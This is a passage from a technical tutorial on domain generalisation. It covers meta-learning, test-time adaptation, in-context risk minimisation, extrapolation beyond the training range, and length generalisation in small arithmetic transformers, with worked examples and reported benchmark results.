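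Their own method groups examples for which the model makes the same prediction and matches features across domains only within each group. If the model is optimal in every training domain, each group has the same label frequencies in all those domains, so matching no longer conflicts with accuracy. Averaged over five image benchmarks, the method scored 64.6%, compared with 62.6% for domain-adversarial training and 63.3% for ERM. Despite the paper's claim, it was not the best method on every benchmark. Averaging the network's weights during training, without any matching, helped more, raising the score to 66.9%. The two together reached 67.9%. Vuong and colleagues suggest that weight averaging helps because it combines several versions of the features and so retains more information about the causal ones.

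Their theory does not cover the problem IRM was designed for. It assumes that environmental features add nothing to the prediction once the causal features are known, so that the best model in each training domain can also be the best everywhere. In Colored MNIST, colour follows the noisy label and therefore adds information. The shape-only rule is not optimal in either training domain, so a method that requires the lowest possible training error would never select it.

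## Adapting to a new domain with meta-learning and test-time data

An invariant rule gives up some accuracy to work everywhere. If one lung hospital has a normal scanner and another a reversed one, the invariant rule has an error of 10 at both, while the best rule for each hospital has an error of 0.91. A model that could identify the hospital and switch to its rule would cut the error by a factor of eleven.

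Adaptive methods try to learn how the prediction rule should change from one domain to the next. They assume that the new domain is similar enough to the training domains for the learned way of adapting to work there too, which usually means that all the domains come from one meta-distribution. Khoee and colleagues note that this can fail if the training tasks are too few or too alike, or if the new domain differs too much from all of them. The choice of method depends on whether the new domain provides a few labelled examples, only unlabelled inputs, or no data.

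### A few labelled examples

Twenty diagnosed scans from a new hospital are too few to train a network from scratch, so the network needs a good starting point. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed choosing the starting weights by how well the network performs after a little training on a new task. Their method, MAML, works with any model that learns by gradient descent:

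1. Pick several training tasks at random.
2. In each task $i$, start from the shared weights $\theta$ and take one gradient step, or a few, on a handful of labelled examples. This gives $\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
3. Measure the loss of $\theta_i'$ on other examples from the same task.
4. Adjust $\theta$ to lower the sum of these losses, and repeat.

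A new task then requires only step 2. The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i L_i\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)\big),$$

whereas ordinary pretraining on pooled tasks minimises $\sum_i L_i(\theta)$, the loss before any adaptation.

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$ and the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-a)^2$, where $a$ differs between tasks. With a step size of 0.5, one gradient step moves $\theta$ halfway to $a$ and cuts the squared error to a quarter. If $a$ averages zero over the training tasks, MAML starts at $\theta=0$. For a new task with $a=1$, one step reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.25. For $a=10$, one step reduces it from 100 to 25, and getting below 0.25 takes five steps.

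MAML has no advantage over pooling here, because a pooled model would also start at 0. The methods differ when a gradient step corrects more of the error on some tasks than on others. Suppose task A has the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and task B has the loss $(\theta-1)^2$. With the same step size, one step solves B exactly from any starting point, so MAML can start at 0, the best value for A. Pooling starts at 2/3, which minimises the average loss across the two tasks, and one step on A leaves a squared error of 1/9.

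More gradient steps do not help if the model cannot express the new task. If a model predicts the same number $\theta$ for every patient, but the target is 1 for half of the patients and −1 for the rest, the best choice is $\theta=0$, which still gives a mean squared error of 1. *Meta-Learning and Universality* (2017) proves that some deep networks can in principle avoid such limits, because they have starting weights from which gradient descent can approximate any learning algorithm. The proof does not show that training on a given set of tasks will find those weights.

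Finn and colleagues compared MAML with fine-tuning a network pretrained on all the tasks together. In one test, each task was a sine wave with its own amplitude and phase. After MAML training, a network could reconstruct a new wave from five points, even when all five lay in one half of the input range. The pretrained network could not, even with a well-tuned step size. Its best prediction before fine-tuning is the average of all the waves, which resembles few of them.

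In a second test, the network had to distinguish five new classes of photograph after seeing one or five labelled pictures of each. The pictures came from miniImageNet, which has 64 training classes and 24 test classes. With one picture per class, MAML scored 48.7% and a fine-tuning baseline 28.9%, where guessing would give 20%. With five pictures, the scores were 63.1% and 49.8%. The fine-tuning baseline was probably weak, because a nearest-neighbour baseline, which involves no fine-tuning, scored 41.1% with one picture. MAML also adapted faster than a pretrained model when simulated robots had to run in a new direction or at a new speed. On these tasks, pretraining was sometimes worse than starting from random weights.

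These test tasks were new but came from the same family as the training tasks. *Invariant Meta Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Jiang, Xin and colleagues, 2023) tested MAML on tasks from a different image collection. The table shows its accuracy with one and with five labelled pictures per class.

| Test tasks | Training tasks from the same collection | Training tasks from another collection |
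|---|---|---|
| Birds | 48.9%, 64.0% | 40.3%, 53.0% (miniImageNet) |
| Scenes | 57.8%, 71.5% | 46.1%, 59.1% (miniImageNet) |
| miniImageNet | 45.7%, 60.9% | 33.4%, 41.6% (birds) |

The loss was largest after training on birds alone, which fits the warning about training tasks that are too similar. The experiment cannot show whether MAML is still better than fine-tuning outside the family of tasks it was trained on, because Jiang and colleagues' fine-tuning baseline was weak. It scored only 32.1% on miniImageNet with five pictures per class, far below the 49.8% in the earlier comparison. Anyone considering MAML should therefore compare it with a carefully tuned pooled model on the same few labels. The intensive-care comparison of external and local data suggests that the starting point matters less when there are thousands of local labels.

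### No data from the new domain

Without any data from the new domain a model cannot adapt to it, but training can imitate the change of domain. In *Learning to Generalize*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) do this with a method called meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG). At each training step they set aside one or more of the training domains at random. They take a trial gradient step on the remaining domains, measure the loss on the domains they set aside, and then update the original weights to lower both losses. If $F$ is the average loss on the remaining domains and $G$ the average loss on those set aside, the objective is

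$$\min_\theta\ F(\theta)+\beta\,G\big(\theta-\alpha F'(\theta)\big).$$

*From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), which describes MLDG for predicting adverse events in intensive care, explains why the method takes a trial step. If the step helps the hospitals used to compute it but harms the others, the gradient of the second loss reflects the harm.

For a small step, $G(\theta-\alpha F')\approx G(\theta)-\alpha\,G'(\theta)\cdot F'(\theta)$, so the objective is approximately

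$$F(\theta)+\beta\,G(\theta)-\alpha\beta\,F'(\theta)\cdot G'(\theta).$$

The last term lowers the objective where the two gradients point in similar directions, so that a step that improves one group of domains also improves the other. In the lung example, with half the squared error as the loss and a starting rule that predicts zero for everyone, the gradient with respect to the coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is $(-10,-20)$ at the hospital with the normal scanner and $(-10,20)$ at the one with the reversed scanner. The dot product is $100-400=-300$. Raising the coefficient on dust exposure lowers the loss at both hospitals, whereas changing the coefficient on the scan score lowers it at one and raises it at the other.

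If both training hospitals have normal scanners and the variances of $N_1$ and $N_Y$ are each 10 at one hospital and 20 at the other, the gradients are $(-10,-20)$ and $(-20,-40)$. These point in the same direction, so MLDG would use the scan score just as ERM does. For MLDG to avoid this, the training domains must already differ in the way that the test domain will.

A large network can reach zero loss on every training example. Then $F'=0$, so the trial step changes nothing and the MLDG objective is at its minimum. "Cat XOR pixel" minimises the objective as well as "cat" does, so any benefit from MLDG must come from the path that training takes to the minimum.

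Li and colleagues tested MLDG on PACS, which has 9,991 pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Average accuracy was 67.2% for a pooled model and 70.0% for MLDG. MLDG reached only 67.9% with the trial step switched off ($\alpha=0$), so most of the gain came from that step. More than half of the gain came from tests on sketches, where accuracy rose from 53.1% to 59.0%.

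They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using six pole lengths for training and three others for testing. MLDG scored 165 out of 200 and a pooled agent scored 97, though the pooled agent's results varied enormously between runs. A variant of MLDG that penalises the size of the gradient on the domains set aside scored 175. But this variant failed every time on another control problem, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, while standard MLDG failed in 5% of games. A variant's good result on one problem is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

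### What unlabelled inputs can reveal

Unlabelled inputs are often easy to get, and they sometimes identify the domain. The covariance of dust exposure and scan score is 10 at the hospital with the normal scanner and −10 at the hospital with the reversed one, so a few dozen patient records without diagnoses would usually be enough to tell which scanner is in use. The score alone would not be enough, because with normally distributed noise it has the same distribution at both hospitals.

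Even when both variables are recorded, we need an assumption about how domains can differ. Suppose at a third hospital the scanner is normal but dust protects the lungs, so that $Y\leftarrow -X_1+N_Y$. If the noise is symmetric, the inputs there have the same distribution as at the hospital with the reversed scanner, but the correct predictions have the opposite sign. We can rule out this hospital because we know dust is harmful, but we cannot learn this from the unlabelled inputs.

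Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, state when other inputs from a domain can improve a prediction. Let $E$ be the domain, $X$ the input in question and $S$ a set of other inputs from the same domain. They prove that two conditions are necessary:

$$I(E;S\mid X)>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Y;E\mid X)>0.$$

Other inputs $S$ from the same domain can improve an ideal model's prediction from $X$ only if they add to what $X$ reveals about the domain and the domain affects the answer even when $X$ is known. These two conditions are sufficient if $S$ identifies the domain completely. Under pure covariate shift, the domain does not affect the answer once $X$ is known, so an ideal model gains nothing from $S$. A model that is too simple can still gain, for example when it fits a straight line to a curve and the best line depends on where the inputs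 lie.

Both conditions are easy to check on the training domains. One can compare a classifier that identifies the domain from one input with another that identifies it from many, and then test whether adding the domain label to the inputs improves predictions of the target. On PACS, Müller and colleagues found that a single picture was enough to identify the style almost perfectly. On Office-Home, more pictures helped to identify the style, but knowing the style did not help to classify the objects. As expected, context brought no benefit on either dataset. Poor results for adaptive methods on these two standard domain-generalisation benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about problems that meet both conditions.

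### Learning to use unlabelled inputs

The method of Blanchard and colleagues, called marginal transfer learning, treats the whole distribution of inputs as an additional input, so that the predictor has the form $f(P_X,x)$. It compares each new example with the training examples, using the similarity

$$k\big((P,x),(P',x')\big)=k_P(P,P')\,k_X(x,x').$$

A training patient strongly influences the prediction only if both the patient and their hospital resemble the new ones. Making $k_P$ constant turns the method into pooling. Blanchard and colleagues prove that if $P(X)$ fully determines $P(Y\mid X)$, the best predictor of this form does as well in almost every domain as the best rule for that domain alone.

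Blanchard and colleagues built an artificial test that satisfies this condition. The points of each domain fill an ellipse tilted at a random angle, and the label depends on which side of the long axis a point lies on, so the unlabelled points show where the boundary is. Marginal transfer learning did much better than pooling, which they describe as no better than guessing. That is surprising, because the tilts covered only 90 degrees and a fixed line at the middle angle should beat guessing. Marginal transfer learning also had lower errors than pooling when predicting Parkinson's patients' symptom scores from real voice recordings, and on simulated radio signals from pairs of satellites. It was better in nearly all settings of the blood-cell task.

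Adaptive risk minimisation (ARM) extends the idea to neural networks. Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, train a prediction network $g$ with weights $\theta$ together with an adaptation procedure $h$ with weights $\phi$. In each training step they pick a domain, take $K$ examples from it and adapt the prediction network using only the inputs. They then use the labels to measure the loss after adaptation and update both sets of weights:

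$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \ell\big(g(x_k;\theta'),y_k\big)\right],\qquad \theta'=h(\theta,x_1,\dots,x_K;\phi).$$

The structure is the same as in MAML, but adaptation requires no labels. In one version, $h$ is a network that turns each input into a vector and passes the average of these vectors to $g$. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a handwritten character that could be a "2" or an "a". With only two unlabelled characters from the same writer, the adaptive model misclassified it as "2". With 50, which included other examples of the writer's "2" and "a", the model correctly classified it as "a".

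A simpler version of ARM uses batch normalisation. Many image networks contain layers that rescale each feature by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, normally using values saved from training. This version recomputes both values from the test batch, and it draws each training batch from a single domain so that the network learns to work with values computed this way. Subtracting the new mean corrects the error if a new scanner adds 3 to every reading, but it removes evidence of illness if the readings are 3 higher because the patients are sicker.

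### Training on the test inputs

Test-time training, which Yu Sun and colleagues introduced in 2020, updates the network using an auxiliary task whose labels can be generated from the inputs. For images, the usual task is to predict how far an image has been rotated, in multiples of 90 degrees. The network learns this task alongside the main one during training. At test time, a few gradient steps on the rotation loss for each test image change the features that both tasks share. By the same expansion as for MLDG, a small step changes the main loss by about $-\alpha\,L_{\text{main}}'\cdot L_{\text{aux}}'$. The step helps only if the gradients of the two losses point in similar directions in the new domain, which we cannot check without labels from that domain.

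Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on handwritten characters from 35 new writers and on two image collections with corruptions such as blur or noise. They trained on 56 corruptions and tested on 22 others, mostly of different types. The table gives the average accuracy, then the accuracy for the worst writer or corruption.

| Method | New writers | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted Tiny ImageNet |
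|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.1%, 62.9% | 69.8%, 49.6% | 41.4%, 19.3% |
| New batch statistics only | 81.1%, 66.9% | 79.4%, 62.5% | 42.8%, 23.9% |
| Test-time training | 83.4%, 64.1% | 75.6%, 66.6% | 41.4%, 19.7% |
| ARM with batch statistics | 85.7%, 72.6% | 80.9%, 71.1% | 44.9%, 27.7% |

On corrupted CIFAR-10, new batch statistics alone account for 9.6 of the 11.1 points that ARM gained over ERM on average. On handwriting they account for only 1.0 of 5.6 points, and learning to adapt mattered much more. Domain labels also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues filled the training batches with examples from mixed corruptions, the context-network version's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 79.2% to 68.2%. They chose these tests because adaptation seemed likely to help, so the gains are probably larger than they would be on an arbitrary problem.

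ARM can adapt to test inputs that arrive one at a time. When Zhang and colleagues updated the averages after each input, it came close to its full accuracy within 10 inputs on rotated digits and 25 on corrupted Tiny ImageNet.

### Earlier inputs as context

Large language models can adapt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Given "France-Paris Italy-Rome Spain-", a good model continues with "Madrid", because the earlier pairs serve as labelled examples of the task. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) applies the same mechanism to unlabelled inputs from a new domain. Its method, in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on sequences that each contain inputs from a single domain. The network predicts the label of each input $x_j$ from $x_j$ and the earlier inputs $x_1,\dots,x_{j-1}$.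 At test time, the inputs that have already arrived from the new domain serve as context. The network can use a single relevant input, such as an earlier "a" by the same writer, instead of an average over all of them.

Context can also make a relation stable when it would otherwise vary between domains. Suppose lung damage depends on a worker's own dust exposure and on the average pollution in the region. A rule that uses only individual measurements may misjudge the effect of dust, because workers in polluted regions may also breathe more dust at work. Given earlier inputs from the same region as context, the model can estimate the regional average, and one rule with fixed coefficients then works in every region.

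Gupta and colleagues prove that without context, the ideal ICRM predictor is the same as the ideal ERM predictor. As the context grows, its loss in a training domain approaches that of the best rule for that domain, provided the inputs eventually reveal everything relevant about the domain. For new domains, they assume that some underlying features are normally distributed within each of two classes. Suppose a blood test averages 2 for ill patients and −2 for healthy ones in training, and that the unlabelled results at a new hospital form clusters around 5 and 1. A fixed threshold of 0 would class nearly everyone as ill. Labelling the upper cluster as ill fits the training pattern more closely than the reverse, and moves the threshold to about 3. They prove that some in-context algorithm predicts optimally whenever the closer labelling is correct. If the disease lowered the result at the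 new hospital, the algorithm would get most patients wrong.

Gupta and colleagues varied the number of earlier inputs. They also trained a version whose training sequences mixed inputs from all domains, so that it could not learn to recognise a domain from its context. The table shows average accuracy in new domains.

| Test | ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 100 inputs | Mixed version, 100 inputs |
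|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, new writers | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
| Rotated digits | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| Tumours, new hospital | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Corrupted Tiny ImageNet | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

On handwriting and rotated digits, the gain over ERM appears only with context and largely or entirely disappears in the mixed version. This is good evidence that the model adapted to the writer or the rotation. The 22-point gain in detecting tumours is not evidence of adaptation to the new hospital, because it appears even without context and does not depend on the domains. The larger network alone does not explain this gain, since ERM with the same architecture scored 50.1%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context produces better image features.

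The same experiments show that adapting can sharply reduce accuracy. Test entropy minimisation (TENT) updates a network to make its predictions on the test inputs more confident, whether or not they are correct. With 100 inputs, it raised accuracy on tumours from 67.9% to 89.4% but lowered it on corrupted Tiny ImageNet from 31.7% to 2.1%. ARM did poorly on handwriting when it had no inputs to adapt to, scoring 49.5% compared with 84.6% when it had 100. A system that must work from the first patient therefore also needs to be tested without context.

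### Recognising an unfamiliar domain

Unlabelled inputs can also show that a domain is unlike those in training. Müller and colleagues summarise a batch of inputs as a vector and measure its distance from the nearest batches in the training data. If the distance exceeds a threshold chosen on validation data, the system treats the domain as new.

On Colored MNIST, they used this test to choose between a model that relies on colour and a supplied model that relies on shape. Because colour usually predicts the wrong label in the test images, colour and shape indicate the same label in only 30% of them, compared with about 70% or 65% of training images. This difference is obvious in a batch but almost impossible to detect from a single image. With batches, the combined system scored 84.1% in familiar domains and 73.1% in the new one, close to the better of the two models in each case. When it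 judged each image separately, its accuracy in the new domain was 14.0%.

A model can recognise a new domain and still predict poorly in it. Müller and colleagues trained a context-aware model on every season except winter to predict bicycle rentals from the weather. The batch test distinguished winter from the other seasons perfectly, while a test on single inputs did little better than chance. Yet the model's mean squared error rose from 2.09 in the familiar seasons to 5.7 in winter, only slightly below the 6.08 of a model without context. The system could have withheld its winter forecasts, but it had no training data on how rentals respond to winter weather.

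## Predicting beyond the range of the training inputs

The bicycle-rental model identified winter days but forecast their rentals badly, because its training data contained none. A model whose inputs are exactly the causes of the target can fail in the same way. Suppose no patient in the training data breathed in more than 10 units of dust. The data then show how dust damages the lungs only up to 10 units. A causal graph implies that dust still affects the lungs at 30 units, but it doesn't specify how much damage that amount does.

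Christiansen and colleagues proved that nothing can be guaranteed about predictions outside the support of the training inputs without limits on the form of the relation. Suppose the expected target may be any continuous function of its causes, the training data determine this function exactly within their support, and interventions can push the causes outside that support. Then for every prediction rule and every number $c$, some causal model produces the same training data but gives the rule a worst-case squared error at least $c$ above the lowest achievable. This is because a continuous function can match the data up to the edge of their support and still take arbitrarily large or small values beyond it.

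A guarantee is possible, however far the test inputs lie from the training support, if any two permitted functions that agree on that support agree everywhere. Straight lines, quadratics, and smooth curves that continue as straight lines outside the support all have this property. Christiansen and colleagues' method, NILE, fits a smooth curve within the training range, allowing for hidden causes, and continues it as a straight line. Their proof would work equally well with other ways of continuing the curve, so the guarantee depends on how well the chosen continuation matches the true function.

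They also show why anchor regression is hard to extend to nonlinear relations. Suppose the target depends linearly on $X$, but an anchor such as the date can shift $X$ according to any continuous function. If a hidden variable affects both $X$ and the target, every rule except the causal one can have an arbitrarily large error at later dates, because nobody knows how far $X$ will move.

### What common models predict outside the range

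The table shows what four models predict at $x=1.5$ and $x=3$ after training on noise-free values of $y=x^2$, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Model | Prediction at 1.5 | Prediction at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | about 1 | about 1 |
| Least-squares straight line | 1.33 | 2.83 |
| ReLU network that keeps its slope at the edge | about 2 | about 5 |
| Quadratic | 2.25 | 9 |
| Truth | 2.25 | 9 |

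All of these except the straight line can fit the training data almost perfectly, so a test on more inputs between 0 and 1 would not distinguish them. A decision tree divides the range into intervals and predicts the average within each, so every input above the last split gets the same answer. Londschien and colleagues consider this a conservative choice for intensive care, since the tree's predictions stay within the range of observed values, whereas a linear model's may diverge. But if the risk keeps rising, the tree will underestimate it for patients with the most extreme values.

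The quadratic is right only because the true function is quadratic, and even then noise affects its predictions far more outside the training range than within it. With 100 training points and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the quadratic's prediction is about 0.015 in the middle of the range and 0.8 at $x=3$. Adding a cubic term, in case the true function is more complicated, raises the standard error at $x=3$ to about 8.

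A limit on the slope gives a partial guarantee. If every permitted function has a slope between $-K$ and $K$, and every test input lies within $\delta$ of a training input, two permitted functions that agree on the training data can differ by at most $2K\delta$ at any test input. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the interventions remove the influence of hidden causes on $X$, any permitted function that is correct on the training support has a worst-case squared error at most $4\delta^2K^2$ above the lowest achievable worst-case error.

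In the example, the slope of $x^2$ reaches 6 at $x=3$. With $K=6$, the answer must lie between 0.4 and 1.6 at $x=1.1$, but anywhere between −11 and 13 at $x=3$. If we also know that the function never decreases, the second range narrows to between 1 and 13. The value of $K$ has to come from knowledge of the subject. The steepest slope in the training data is 2, and setting $K=2$ would give a range from −3 to 5 at $x=3$, which excludes the true answer of 9.

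### Why ReLU networks become linear

Most units in a ReLU network compute $\max(0,\,a^\top x+b)$, which is zero on one side of a boundary and linear on the other. In a network with one hidden layer, moving away from the origin in a fixed direction switches each unit on or off at most once. After the last switch, the output changes linearly with distance from the origin.

This argument does not show how far away the last switch is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the slope comes within $\epsilon$ of its final value at a distance of order $1/\epsilon$. The proof covers extremely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained in very small steps. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions along each direction outside the training range. The final slope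 depends on the training data and the direction, so the prediction of 5 in the table is approximate.

ReLU networks can therefore extrapolate only functions that are nearly linear along each direction from the origin. In the experiments, they failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which bends at zero but is linear along each of these directions.

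Even for a linear target, a network's accuracy outside the training range depends on the training inputs. Xu and colleagues prove that, given enough examples, the network learns the target everywhere if the training inputs surround the origin in all directions. When they restricted some inputs to positive values or held one constant, the errors outside the range were much larger. They link this to spurious features, as when camels appear only in deserts and the training data therefore lacks some combinations of animal and background.

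Changing the type of unit changes which functions a network can extrapolate. A two-layer network whose units square their input can extrapolate a quadratic, but a four-layer one cannot, because the extra layers produce higher powers. The user therefore has to know roughly what form the target function takes before choosing the network.

### New combinations of familiar values

Often each feature stays within its training range and only the combinations of features are new. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, give the example of a model that predicts lightning from temperature and rainfall, trained on the west coast of the United States and used on the east coast. The west coast's rainy season is also its cold season, so warm, wet weather is rare in the training data, even though the data include both warm days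 and wet days.

Some methods assume that the target is additive, $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ can be any functions. Suppose the average lightning score is 1 on cold, dry days, 3 on cold, wet days and 4 on warm, dry days. Rain adds 2 and warmth adds 3, so the average score on warm, wet days must be $1+2+3=6$. If the training data contained no cold, dry days, the score on warm, wet days could be anything. Adding 10 to $f_1$ for warm days and subtracting 10 from $f_2$ for dry days would not change the scores for cold, wet days or warm, dry days, but it would raise the prediction for warm, wet days by 10.

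For features with a limited number of values, Dong and Ma prove that extrapolation works under two conditions:

- Every value of each feature that occurs in the test domain also occurs in training.
- The combinations that occur in training form a single connected network. One must be able to get from any value to any other through combinations that occur, as from "wet" to "cold" to "dry" to "warm".

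How well the combinations connect also determines how much errors grow. Dong and Ma measure this growth by the largest possible ratio

$$\tau=\sup_{f,g}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[(f(X)-g(X))^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[(f(X)-g(X))^2]},$$

where $f$ and $g$ are additive functions. If the three kinds of training day are equally common and every test day is warm and wet, $\tau$ is 9, because an error of 1 in each of the three scores can add up to an error of 3. (Their general bound gives 12.) If only 1% of training days are cold and dry and the other two kinds are equally common, $\tau$ is about 104.

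For continuous features, they assume that each feature has the same distribution in both domains and that every pair of features is jointly normal. For two features with training correlation $\rho$, the ratio is at most $2/(1-|\rho|)$, a bound of 4 when the correlation is 0.5 and 200 when it is 0.99.

An ordinary network lacks this guarantee because it can also represent interactions between features. Dong and Ma show that a pair of two-layer networks can agree perfectly on the training distribution and differ greatly outside its support. But the assumption of additivity may be false. If lightning requires both warmth and moisture, the score on warm, wet days could be 20 instead of 6. An additive function can fit any three scores for the other kinds of day, so the mistake could not be detected from the training data.

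### Noise that reaches beyond the range

Additivity does not help when a single feature goes outside its training range. Shen and Meinshausen (2023) found in *Engression* that noise in the training data can help, if it is added before the nonlinear function is applied. Most regression models assume $Y=g(X)+\eta$, with the noise $\eta$ added at the end. Shen and Meinshausen instead assume $Y=g(X+\eta)$, as when the recorded dust level differs from the amount a worker breathed.

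Suppose $g(z)=z^2$, the training inputs run from 0.5 to 1, and the noise is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. With unlimited data, we can work out $g$ beyond 1 as follows:

1. The median of the noise is zero, so the median of $Y$ at each input $x$ is $g(x)$. This gives $g$ between 0.5 and 1.
2. At $x=0.5$, the 90th percentile of $Y$ is 0.81. We know from the medians that $g(0.9)=0.81$, so the 90th percentile of the noise is 0.4.
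3. At $x=1$, the 90th percentile of $Y$ is 1.96. The noise has the same distribution there, so $g(1.4)=1.96$.

Higher percentiles extend the curve to 1.5. In general, Shen and Meinshausen prove that their method recovers $g$ up to the largest training input plus the largest value of the noise, so more noise allows extrapolation further out. They assume that $g$ is smooth, nonlinear and either always rising or always falling, that the noise is symmetric, and that the model is correct. Reaching $x=3$ in the example would take noise of up to 2 in either direction, but this would push some inputs below zero, where the square falls instead of rising.

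Ordinary regression misses this information because it estimates only the mean or the median. Engression trains a network $g(x,\varepsilon)$ to turn an input and a random number into a sample from the whole distribution of $Y$. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[|Y-g(X,\varepsilon)|-\tfrac12\,|g(X,\varepsilon)-g(X,\varepsilon')|\Big],$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are independent. The first term pulls the samples towards the observed targets, and the second keeps them from all collapsing onto the median.

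If the noise is actually added after the function is applied, engression loses its guarantee. Shen and Meinshausen analysed a quadratic relation with only two distinct training inputs and found that engression then approaches a straight line. With inputs of 0.5 and 1 and $y=x^2$, the line is $1.5x-0.5$, which gives 4 at $x=3$, less than half the true value of 9. They still call this a useful fallback, since ordinary quadratic regression has no unique solution from two inputs.

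They also tested engression on air pollution measurements, training networks to predict nitrogen oxides from hydrocarbons using only the quarter of the data with the lowest hydrocarbon levels. Networks trained by least squares gave similar predictions within that range but widely scattered ones beyond it, especially when they had many layers. Engression with the same architectures stayed accurate for some distance beyond the range and then drifted moderately. The scatter is compatible with the results of Xu and colleagues, because networks that all continue in nearly straight lines can still have different slopes.

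Comparing the predictions of several trained networks can therefore reveal an unfamiliar input. Agreement is weaker evidence that an input is familiar, since a hundred decision trees would all predict about 1 at $x=3$. Training data also can't show where the noise enters, because noise added at the end, with a spread that depends on $x$, can produce exactly the same data within the training range.

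### Building in a symmetry or an algorithm

A known symmetry lets us infer the outputs for new inputs from those for familiar ones. If we know that $f(-x)=f(x)$, data between 0 and 1 also determine the function between −1 and 0, but not at 3. If we know that doubling the input always quadruples the output, then $f(3)=16f(0.75)=16\times0.5625=9$. Data augmentation uses symmetries similarly, for instance by adding rotated or recoloured copies of training images. Christiansen and colleagues describe it as enlarging the support. Pretraining on broader data can also enlarge the support.

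For some problems, we know part of the algorithm and can build it into the network. For example, the shortest distance to a town is the minimum, over its neighbours, of the neighbour's distance plus the length of the connecting road. A graph neural network, which repeatedly combines information from neighbouring points, usually adds up the neighbours' contributions, so it has to learn to approximate the minimum. That approximation may fail for roads longer than those in the training data. If the architecture computes the minimum directly, the network only has to learn addition, which is linear.

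Xu and colleagues proved in a simplified case that this approach works. In experiments on shortest paths and two other problems, networks with suitable built-in steps and training data also predicted well on graphs with new sizes, structures and road lengths. They acknowledge that finding the right steps takes knowledge of the problem or an extensive search.

### Adding longer numbers

Length generalisation, where a model trains on short sequences and must handle longer ones, is the same problem with discrete inputs. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) considers a transformer that has learned to add two three-digit binary numbers without error. There are only 64 such pairs, so the model may have memorised the answers instead of learning to carry. It could even carry correctly for three digits and do something else for four, because the training objective does not constrain its outputs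 on longer inputs.

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) examines such a failure in a very small transformer trained to add two-digit numbers. Adding one column of decimal digits involves two digits and a possible carry from the previous column, so there are 200 cases. The 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers include every case, and so provide every rule needed for longer sums. The model trained on these sums answered 92% of them correctly. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, so that 49+07 became 049+007, the model's accuracy fell to 0.08%.

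Including the longer format in training raised accuracy on such sums to 44%, but accuracy on genuine three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds column stayed at zero. The answer to a two-digit sum has a 1 in the hundreds place if there is a carry and a 0 otherwise. The model had learned to use that place as a marker for the carry, which fits every training example but cannot produce the 5 in 241+320=561. Training on examples aimed at this fault reversed the tendency, but accuracy on three-digit sums reached only 2.5–4.5% because the lower digits were often wrong. Further training on examples that linked the upper and lower digits raised accuracy to 54–70%, compared with 31–42% after the same amount of other data. Each repair depended on someone diagnosing the fault and choosing suitable examples.

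Shintani also tested a simple program that answers from the digit combinations in its training data. On one split of the sums, its test accuracy rose from 9.1% to 100% when it could use the fact that $a+b=b+a$. On sums with long chains of carries, its accuracy was zero with or without this fact.

Earlier transformers had similar difficulties. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reviews attempts to help them with reversed digits, position markers or written intermediate steps, which typically extended the usable length two or three times with high but imperfect accuracy. Recent results still depend heavily on what the designers supply:

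- In *Rational Transductors* (2026), a two-layer transformer trained on numbers of 10 to 40 digits got no sums right at 100 digits. A model with a built-in finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, learned the exact rule for addition in tests of up to 1,000 digits.
- *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes that standard transformers struggle to extend binary addition to longer numbers without hints that mark the position of each digit.
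- *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained transformers on addition with the digits reversed. They failed beyond the training length when they learned this task alone, but succeeded when they also trained on longer examples of related tasks, often up to the length of those examples.
- *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* showed its models the intermediate steps of each calculation. Numbers of at most three digits were then enough for learning addition, and numbers of at most five digits for multiplication.

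The transformers in Shintani's study and in *Rational Transductors* were tiny and learned only addition, so their failures are not evidence of how well large language models do arithmetic. The failures do show that a model can be trained on every step of an algorithm without learning the algorithm.

### When training data determine a rule exactly

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, ask when any learner could succeed at such tasks. They arrange all possible inputs in a hierarchy of growing finite sets,

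$$\mathcal{X}_1\subset\mathcal{X}_2\subset\mathcal{X}_3\subset\cdots,$$

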